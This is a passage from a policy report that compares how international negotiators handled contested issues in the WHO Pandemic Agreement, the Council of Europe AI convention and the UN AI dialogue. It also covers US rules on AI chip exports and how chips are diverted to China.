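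The meeting ended without an annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) says that the co-chairs reported significant progress on both access and benefits, and that members planned further sessions for January, February and March 2027. That timetable effectively ruled out a special Assembly in 2026. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the target is again May 2027. The reported progress is weak evidence that the group will meet this second deadline, because Da Silva Nunes was similarly encouraging in September 2025, eight months before the first one passed.

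### Did postponement save the agreement?

The sequence of events gives some support to the view that moving the PABS details to an annex helped negotiators reach agreement. They failed in May 2024, when each issue depended on the others, and succeeded in 2025 after the move. They finished 35 articles, which the working group has no mandate to reopen. In *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a commentary from Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Buder (2026) also sees a benefit in the later extension, because members did not force a complex system into a premature compromise.

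But other things changed between 2024 and 2025. The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO and stayed away from the talks. Greenup and Morich report that some observers thought delegations became more constructive because of its absence and because funding cuts increased the sense of urgency. Developing countries also won the 20 per cent target in the core text, so they were being asked to postpone only part of the bargain.

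The evidence up to November 2026 suggests that postponement moved the deadlock to the annex without resolving it. The dispute over access and benefits still blocks the agreement, as it did in 2024, and no state has any obligations under the agreement. If success means signature or entry into force, the core agreement has not yet succeeded. Postponement did save an agreed wording, which will be valuable if the annex follows.

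WHO's members had meanwhile amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. They approved the amendments in 2024 without waiting for PABS, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. The comparison is imperfect because amending existing rules is easier than launching a new treaty, but it shows that governments could improve some of their defences against pandemics while the dispute continued.

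### The case for and against the precondition

The precondition mainly protects countries that expect to supply pathogens. Without it, enough governments might have ratified the main agreement and then left the annex unfinished. Developing countries that joined would have had to strengthen surveillance, and so find more pathogens, with no guarantee of vaccines in return. Leaving would have been slow, because a party cannot give notice until two years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year. The threat to expel inspectors in the invented bargain was much quicker to carry out. The precondition also lets parliaments see what PABS will require of their countries before they ratify.

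It gives developing countries leverage over governments that want the main text. Ramakrishnan describes negotiators from developed countries, WHO staff and others urging developing countries to compromise and move towards the EU's proposals, to show that international cooperation still works, possibly without the United States. The developing countries answered that a treaty was worth adopting only if it changed the parties' rights and duties. Ramakrishnan's publisher shares their position, but his account of their answer is consistent with what African delegations said in public.

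The leverage may be smaller than it looks. In 2025 Think Global Health said it was unclear what leverage any country had when the whole treaty depended on the annex. Either side can block the annex, but it would lose the main agreement too, and developing countries could lose more. They are still waiting for what Think Global Health describes as the first international commitments to diversify the manufacture of medical products. If a pandemic began before the annex was ready, companies could probably still get pathogen sequences through existing channels, but poorer states would have no contracts guaranteeing them doses.

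The delay also holds up work that has little to do with PABS. Under the 2025 resolution, the working group must finish the annex before it prepares the rules for the parties' first conference or the structure of a global supply network. WHO's secretariat may begin its own preparations, and the resolution urges states to follow the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic comes first. Developing countries sought binding commitments because voluntary sharing had failed them during COVID-19. In May 2026, Spain cited ongoing outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola as a reason to finish the annex.

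Governments could have set a milder precondition by opening the agreement for signature in 2025 and delaying only its entry into force until the annex was ready. No duties would have applied before then, so the bargain would have been about as well protected, and governments could have begun their national ratification procedures. The gain might have been small, since few parliaments would want to ratify a treaty whose most expensive part was missing.

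Changing the clause now would be difficult. Only parties can use the agreement's amendment procedure, and there can be no parties until states can sign. The Health Assembly would presumably have to adopt a revised text, which would encourage members to reopen other articles. Alternatively, members could vote, as Colombia suggested, and a majority could approve an annex over the objections of a few. But the outvoted governments could still refuse to ratify the agreement, and if they included the home countries of the main vaccine manufacturers, PABS would have far fewer vaccines to distribute.

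## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote a binding treaty on AI in about two years. Its negotiators worked this quickly partly by narrowing or omitting the most contested matters, and they put the detailed method for assessing risks on a separate, non-binding track. Unlike the Pandemic Agreement, the treaty has no unfinished annex, so governments could sign it as soon as it opened for signature in September 2024. However, by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, and it was not in force.

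The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with all three, from design to retirement. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the drafters did not intend to create new human rights, and the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI. The treaty contains no rules on chips or their diversion.

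### The committee and its drafting group

From 2019 to 2021, a preparatory committee examined whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. The Committee on AI took over in 2022 and wrote the text. It included the Council's 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states, among them the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, as listed in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Council admitted interested states that shared its values, and China was not among them. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

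In September 2022 the committee set up a smaller drafting group, which reported to the full committee. Only potential parties to the treaty could join, so American diplomats could help write a European human rights treaty in closed meetings that European rights groups could not attend.

Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked the committee to admit them to its drafting group or at least let them observe it. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that four member states' delegations supported closer observation when the committee discussed the request in January 2023. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, answered that the Council's practice of involving outsiders did not entitle them to attend every discussion, and that civil society had already contributed extensively to the preparatory work. He proposed that the full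 committee meet before and after each drafting session. Observers could suggest wording before the session, and within days after it they would receive the new draft with reasons for the changes. The committee accepted his proposal and kept the drafting group closed to observers.

Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives another explanation, citing the news site Euractiv. The United States reportedly asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also claimed that the Council's staff, under American pressure, recorded the proposal as a decision although the committee had never formally adopted it. The official report treats it as a proper decision, and the committee in any case upheld it in January.

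The American reason and the chair's are compatible, since governments often find it easier to retreat from a position they haven't stated publicly. Even so, civil society groups complained in July 2023 that the closed meetings contradicted the committee's own terms of reference, as CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI* recounts. Civil society had attended every meeting of the preparatory committee, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. When the treaty opened for signature, the Council's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, credited an "open and inclusive approach", in a statement quoted in JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). Her description fits the full committee better than the drafting group. Because of the secrecy, there is also little public evidence of what each negotiating party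 conceded.

### Private companies

The first draft, known as the zero draft, covered only AI systems run by the public sector, according to Statewatch. In comments compiled in September 2022, several delegations asked for the treaty to cover the private sector too. The British delegation did not, which seemed to match the American position.

The dispute over whether to cover private companies remained unresolved after two readings of the draft. At the committee's January 2024 meeting, an American-led effort to limit the obligations to public bodies led to a stalemate. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign.

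Both sides also faced outside pressure. That same week, the American software industry association SIIA wrote to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, to oppose binding standards for private industry. SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) argued that Congress was still debating its own rules and should not lose that authority to "an unelected European body". According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), more than 90 civil society organisations and academics wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally, and warned of a "hollowed-out Convention".

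Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe (2024) treaty text, parties must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the explanatory report, these measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary.

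If a city council pays a contractor to screen job applicants with AI, the treaty's obligations would apply in full once it is in force for that country. If a supermarket uses the same software, how the treaty applies depends on the government's declaration. Norway has declared that it will apply the main obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, a law it adopted in 2024. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without specifying them in its declaration.

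The final text goes further than the zero draft, which left out private companies, but falls short of the equal treatment that civil society wanted. It includes companies in the core agreement but lets each government decide how to regulate them, so the negotiators no longer had to agree on that. This differs from a parallel track because no group continued to negotiate common rules for companies after the treaty was finished.

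### National security and defence

Defence was easier to exclude because the Council's founding statute already puts it outside the organisation's remit. The drafters copied the statute's wording, so the treaty does not cover "matters relating to national defence". According to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023), the draft excluded defence by June 2023, and governments were discussing a broader exemption for national security.

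Civil society groups objected to blanket exemptions for either in a July statement, ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The final text gives governments most of what they wanted on security. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, but these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

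The explanatory report is meant to keep the national security exemption narrow. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake, and dual-use systems remain covered to the extent that governments intend them for other purposes. If police and an intelligence service use the same face recognition system, the treaty would cover using it to search for a burglar but might not cover using it to search for a spy.

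A government could still claim the national security exemption for a doubtful use of AI. The treaty relies on oversight bodies within each country and requires parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. It creates no international court to rule on such claims. Members of the Council must still obey the European Convention on Human Rights, which also applies to security services, but that would not help much against non-members such as the United States or Japan.

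### Research

The third exemption covers research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". It does not apply if developers test a system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train a recruitment model on invented job applications without being covered by the treaty, but the treaty would probably apply if the laboratory used the model to reject real applicants.

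The drafters intended that once a system becomes available for use, it should in principle comply with the treaty, including in how its makers designed and developed it. Parties must also, as appropriate, exchange information about significant risks that arise in research.

The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether the term covers a frontier model that a company might use internally for months before selling it. The treaty's closest provision to the testing duty in the imagined treaty is Article 16, under which parties must require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess for itself whether a ban or moratorium is needed on uses it considers incompatible with human rights.

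### HUDERIA, a method on its own track

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and the Council's staff presented a draft to the committee in January 2023. Schneider proposed "two separate tracks", with the treaty due by 15 November 2023 and HUDERIA by the end of 2024.

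He also proposed dividing the subject into three levels:

- a general duty to assess risks, in the treaty
- a non-binding method to guide the parties
- a practical model, also non-binding, for carrying out the method

The committee agreed to treat HUDERIA as a stand-alone, non-binding document. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023), a revised draft would return to the committee only after the treaty talks had finished, and this decision would not prejudice negotiations on the treaty's own risk provisions. The committee adopted HUDERIA in November 2024, six months after ministers adopted the treaty.

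The method has four main steps, which users repeat over a system's life. Suppose a ministry plans to use AI to detect fraud in welfare claims. It would first study the context, including who depends on the payments and what the system would decide. It would then involve people the system could affect, assess how likely and how serious the harms are, and draw up a plan to reduce them. If the ministry later changed the system or used it for another benefit, it would go through the steps again.

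HUDERIA is not legally binding. Article 16 of the convention is, and it requires parties to adopt measures that consider the severity and probability of harm, monitor and document risks, and take account of affected people's views where appropriate. Governments can meet these duties with their own methods. HUDERIA was designed to let national authorities adapt it to local conditions, but this flexibility makes it harder to compare assessments between countries.

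Separating HUDERIA from the treaty worked much more smoothly than separating the annex from the WHO's pandemic agreement. The treaty did not depend on HUDERIA, so a delay to the method could not have stopped governments from signing. No government seems to have expected HUDERIA in return for accepting the treaty, whereas developing countries cannot get their guaranteed vaccines without the pandemic annex. HUDERIA is therefore good evidence that negotiators can postpone technical guidance, but weak evidence that they can postpone the benefits one side expects in exchange for its agreement.

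### Why the negotiators finished quickly

The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, less than four months after the stalled January meeting. The timing suggests that the compromise on companies removed the main obstacle. Negotiators had first hoped to finish by September 2023, and then missed a November deadline.

The negotiations had several advantages besides the exemptions. The preparatory committee had spent two years on the groundwork, and the participants already shared many human rights obligations. They also asked less of one another than parties to an arms control treaty do, because the convention mostly applied existing obligations to a new technology.

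The EU wanted to finish negotiating its AI Act before the treaty, and in August 2022 the European Commission told EU governments to refrain from engaging further in the treaty talks, according to Euractiv reporting that Statewatch cites. The Act passed in March 2024, so the treaty might not have come much sooner even if the governments had settled the dispute over companies in 2023.

### Signatures and ratifications

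By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Montenegro, Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland |
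| May to December 2025 | Ukraine, Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| January to June 2026 | Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania |

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more governments had ratified on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

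All five governments that had reportedly threatened not to sign the convention signed it, but none had ratified it. The compromise on companies may have persuaded them to sign, but the text may not yet bind them to anything.

### An emptied core or a first step?

The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Governments also have leeway under the treaty. Most of the obligations require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can rely on existing laws, and a state with reasonably good ones might be able to join without changing much. In 2023 some governments also pushed to turn rights such as data protection and non-discrimination into more general principles, and the final text lists both as principles.

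Supporters value the same flexibility. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The treaty also lets governments do more later, and its drafters expected parties that chose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach as they gained experience of regulating companies. Each party must report within two years on what it has done about both public bodies and private companies, which would let others see whether its approach was developing.

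The Council's 1981 convention on personal data gives this argument some support. It took four years to enter into force, but eventually gained nine parties from outside the organisation. Governments agreed on a protocol to modernise it in 2018, 37 years after it opened for signature, which would be a long time to wait for better rules on AI.

The AI treaty may also not develop in the direction its supporters want. A party can amend its declaration on companies at any time, and could weaken its approach as well as strengthen it. Every party must accept changes to the treaty itself, although a separate protocol could bind only those that chose to join. The conference of the parties, which would discuss such additions, cannot meet until the treaty is in force. It could eventually propose stricter duties for companies, but military AI would remain outside the Council's remit, and the UN's dialogue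 on AI also excludes it.

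## The United Nations dialogue on AI: parallel themes without a core treaty

The Council of Europe's negotiators had a treaty to finish and could decide what to leave out of it. At the United Nations, governments have also divided AI into themes and discussed them in parallel, but they are not negotiating a treaty. The UN process therefore gives some evidence of what separate tracks can achieve without a core agreement to support or delay.

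### Two bodies with a civilian remit

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states can vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adopted its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote. Governments had promised both bodies a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation.

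The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and can add shorter briefs. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

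The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss seven subjects, from safety to open-source models. It has no power to adopt rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The resolution schedules only two sessions, in 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly is to consider the future of both bodies when it reviews the Compact in September 2027.

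Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, and governments tightened this limit as they drafted the resolution. An early version, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), only recalled that the Compact's own commitments concerned the non-military domain. The United Nations draft of 24 June applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the text of 17 July extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. This wording stayed in the final text. The Panel therefore cannot assess AI targeting systems, even if its members consider them important.

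Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a group of experts that has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The General Assembly's disarmament committee discusses other military uses of AI.

This division keeps arms control disputes out of the civilian talks, but the same technology has both civilian and military uses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Geneva meeting that AI "does not respect that line" and that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The Panel can study a model but not the military uses that some governments fear most.

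### Six months of preparation and two days in Geneva

The co-chairs of the first Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, began consultations in January 2026. Over six months they received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

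Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, institutions and computing power) first. Most other groups put safety first. This split is between governments as a whole and everyone else, so it is not a basis for trading capacity for safety. A university that cares most about safety has no treaty commitments to offer, and the ranking does not show how rich and poor governments differed.

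The session took place on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while Tammsaar cited more than 4,000 participants and 170 countries. Besides the plenary meetings, the organisers planned discussions on four themes, or "clusters". The table follows their outline in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*.

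| Cluster | Subjects | Planned time |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | 6 July, afternoon |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps, computing power, open-source software, open data and open models | 6 July, afternoon |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safety, and the compatibility of different countries' rules | 7 July, morning |
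| Human rights | Rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight | 7 July, morning |

The two clusters in each half-day met at the same time in separate rooms. A government representative and someone from another group, such as a company or university, jointly chaired each discussion. The United Nations asked states to nominate a minister or someone of similar rank. The discussions were meant to produce practical ideas for the co-chairs' summary, and participants had no text to negotiate.

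On the second morning in Geneva, the discussions of safety and human rights took place at the same time, so a delegation with only one AI expert had to choose between them. It mainly lost a chance to speak. In a treaty negotiation, this would be a serious handicap, because other governments could settle a clause in the delegation's absence.

The clusters also overlapped more than their titles suggest. The organisers put open models, which users can download and run themselves, under bridging divides. These models can save a poorer country the cost of building its own, but users can also remove their safeguards. A full discussion of either access or safety therefore has to consider both the needs of poorer countries and the removal of safeguards.

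### What governments asked for

In February, the US White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June, a State Department official took a slightly softer line, still opposing global standards but expressing interest in coordinating on actual harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

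The United States sent an adviser rather than a minister to the Dialogue, though Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent or on the edge. Katie Strickland, of the White House science and technology office, spoke mainly about adopting AI. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she calls voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach to AI security agile enough to meet new challenges. She also hoped that spreading American AI to partner countries would create opportunities for bilateral diplomacy. If the United States can offer its technology country by country, it has little reason to include that technology in a common UN package.

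China, which wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, chose to speak on capacity. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, addressed the discussion on bridging divides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). China was also building its own forum. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). None of the signatories was Western and few were African. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion in which some experts thought the organisation was more for show than a source of clear commitments.

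Developing countries were more specific about what they wanted. Pakistan called inclusion without investment "an empty promise" and asked for shared computing power and progress on a proposed Global Fund for AI, which Zimbabwe also supported. Indonesia's minister described her country's principle as "capacity before compliance". Germany wanted developers to build in safety from the start. Bahrain reported that it was leading exploratory work towards a study of a possible global AI treaty, so the idea of a core agreement was still at a very early stage.

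Human rights divided the participants too. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention them, and neither did the statements of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars published by EJIL: Talk!, concludes that access to AI is the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. The article may be right about the level of interest, but access is expensive and someone has to provide it.

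### A summary instead of an agreement

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Governments had not negotiated its wording and it does not bind them. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
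- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions need sustained investment.
- Human rights, and particularly the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

Few delegations would object to any of these, and none would commit a government to spend money or change a law. AI safety is also missing as a separate subject, although most non-governmental groups had ranked it first and one of the four clusters was about it. The nearest equivalent is protecting children from harm. The choice is understandable, since co-chairs looking for agreement among more than 160 governments will tend to pick subjects on which governments already agree.

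The co-chairs noted that views still diverged on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

### Overlapping tracks in the data governance group

A smaller UN body shows what can go wrong when tracks cover nearly the same ground. The Global Digital Compact asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance, with members from governments, business, civil society and the technical community. The group first met in May 2025 and had to send the General Assembly a progress report by September 2026. It divided its work into four tracks:

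- principles of data governance
- interoperability, or making different countries' data systems work together
- sharing the benefits of data
- flows of data, including across borders

Several participants described the results in a September 2025 discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025). Carl Gahnberg of the non-profit Internet Society said that there was "a ton of overlaps" and that the tracks approached similar issues from different angles. For example, a hospital network might want to send patient records abroad to train a diagnostic model. This plan raises questions about privacy principles, technical formats, the patients' share in any benefits, and cross-border rules, so it belongs on all four tracks. An organisation wanting to comment might have to make nearly the same submission four times.

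Renata Avila, who helped to run the interoperability track, worried that this complexity would hurt developing countries and non-governmental groups most, because they have much at stake but few people to follow so many discussions. She proposed a single calendar of deadlines and had members of her own track list its overlaps with the others. The group also spent its first two meetings agreeing on its terms of reference, partly because members had different ideas of what data governance was. They still disagreed about its scope when they divided up the subject.

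The group's way of handling disagreement is more promising. Under its "modified consensus", the report can include positions that everyone accepts. Where members disagree, they can try to agree on a description of their differences, and if they can't, the chair summarises the discussion. Nick Ashton-Hart, who helped to run the track on benefits, said that opposing views would appear where they were relevant rather than in an annex, and that no member could block the whole report by objecting. He thought the differences in a report could be as interesting as the agreements.

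The participants spoke a year before the report was due, so they could describe the method but not say whether it worked. The method also suits a report better than a treaty, because officials can learn from an accurate account of why two governments disagree about data flows, but they can't enforce it.

### Little to exchange

In the hypothetical bargain over inspections and chips, each government could refuse what the other wanted until it received something in return. In the Dialogue, governments have almost nothing to refuse. Indonesia can ask for capacity and Germany for built-in safety, and neither loses anything by ignoring the other. "Capacity before compliance" was only a statement of priorities in Geneva. In a treaty negotiation, it would be a demand about who acts first, like the developing countries' insistence on vaccine contracts before they share pathogens.

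Keeping the themes unlinked also has an advantage, because a dispute over one cannot stop work on the others. Delegates disagreed over human rights but still discussed computing power. By contrast, governments still cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement because of a dispute over one annex.

Parallel themes can still influence what governments take up later, and child protection is the clearest example. Guterres proposed a pledge on AI and children, and Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, urged governments and companies to act without waiting for all 193 states to agree on a framework. A group of willing countries could act on child protection without a UN treaty.

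The Panel gives delegations a common set of facts. In its preliminary report, published a week before the session, the Panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warns that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's work. The nuclear fuel study of 1977–80 also avoided recommendations, but it still seems to have influenced American policy a few years later, so shared evidence can affect policy, though slowly.

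The same report shows why a bargain on capacity would be hard to make at the UN. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. Poorer countries want computing power, but most of it is in these two countries, and the US government rejects global governance of AI.

A fund would give the UN something of its own to offer. For example, donors could support computing centres in countries that agreed to report serious AI incidents, which would link two of the themes. But Baerbock said in July that it was too early to discuss amounts, and the countries calling for the fund did not present it as payment for accepting safety rules.

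### The case for an inclusive forum

Supporters of the Dialogue think it should not be judged by the commitments it produces. The organisers argued in the UN's announcement, carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), that countries with advanced AI industries had written most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences had had the least say. For example, only potential parties to the Council of Europe's treaty could join its drafting group. At the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

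Expectations were also modest from the start. Diplomats and experts who met in February expected the Dialogue to build shared understanding and trust rather than deliver final answers immediately, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). This is a reasonable aim for a first session. Governments that have never regulated AI may need to learn what they want before they can bargain over it, and they might be reluctant to support a treaty written without them.

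Aneja and Gupta accept much of this case. They praise the consultations for asking participants how the Dialogue should work and whether it would add anything. But they object that many of the harms under discussion are already well documented, and that the UN lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from harms that are clear enough to justify obligations, such as mandatory disclosure by AI companies. They also question whether more access to AI is always desirable, while the EJIL: Talk! article treats wider access as the best hope of agreement.

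The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that wide participation makes agreement more legitimate but also harder to reach. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a harder test of whether governments can agree. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the September review of the Compact and will be the first text governments negotiate in this process. The data group's method could keep one objection from stopping the work, but a list of differences would not amount to common understandings.

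The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate and put into practice. This would give the dialogue's themes a core text, and governments would have to decide whether that text could take effect before the annexes were finished.

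## Agreements to supply AI chips and the risk of diversion

At the UN meeting in Geneva, poorer countries asked for shared computing power, but the United States preferred to supply its AI technology through agreements with partners it chose. In May 2025 it signed a framework with the United Arab Emirates, and that December it launched Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. It did both while still deciding how its export regulations should deal with diversion. In November 2026 it decided to require a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

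### How chips reach the wrong users

Suppose a Chinese company wants 1,000 advanced American chips that the United States will not license for China. It could buy them through a trader in a third country. The trader would tell the manufacturer that the chips are for customers there, then sell them to a second trader, who would ship them to China. The company could also create a false end user by setting up a firm in the third country with local directors and ordering far more chips than the firm's data centre needs. Resale hides where the chips end up, but a trader with a large order has to name a believable customer, so a smuggler may also need a false end user to hide who is buying them.

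Inspectors can detect these methods because the chips are missing from the place where the buyer said they would be. Remote use is harder to detect. A Chinese company signs a contract with a data centre in, say, Malaysia, sends its data over the internet and trains its model there. Counting the chips, as nuclear inspectors measure uranium, would not reveal this because all of them would still be in place.

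American law was unclear about remote use of AI chips for several years. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not specify whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they could not buy, apparently legally.

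Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than expected for the size of their economies. The National Law Review article attributes this to new data centres that supplied computing power to China, and adds that some of the chips probably went on to China.

The rankings are a poor measure of diversion, though. A country that imports 100,000 chips may use nearly all of them itself, or rent half to Chinese companies and resell a tenth, and its import total would be the same. Trade figures can also record where a company bought its chips rather than where it runs them. A good estimate would require knowing how many chips are in each data centre and which customers use them, information that operators have had little reason to publish. It would also depend on whether rented chips count as diverted, and the law was unclear on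 this until November 2026.

### The UAE: a framework first and rules later

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. Industry and American allies protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but did not fully specify what the replacement would contain, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

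The United States and the UAE signed their framework for cooperation on AI in the same month. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) describes an exchange in which approved Emirati buyers would receive AI chips and servers, and the UAE would make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The UAE also committed to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology, a commitment BIS later cited.

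Chip exports still required a licence under the framework. In November 2025, six months after Trump announced AI projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, provided they met security and reporting requirements. By July 2026 the UAE had received a first batch of next-generation chips, according to a Gulf News report cited in Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*.

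That month, 14 months after the framework, BIS set out more lasting terms for the UAE. It moved the country out of groups it flags for chemical, biological and missile concerns and into a favoured group that includes Japan and South Korea, but it kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except for recipients it approves by name.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips under the July 2026 rule |
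|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed for 270 days |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| State-owned corporations and other companies | Licence needed unless BIS approves the company |

The easier access applies only to the UAE government and approved companies, as Hawkins (2026) reported in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*. Some press coverage made the change sound broader, and the National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) criticised reports that described the goods as licence-free for the whole country.

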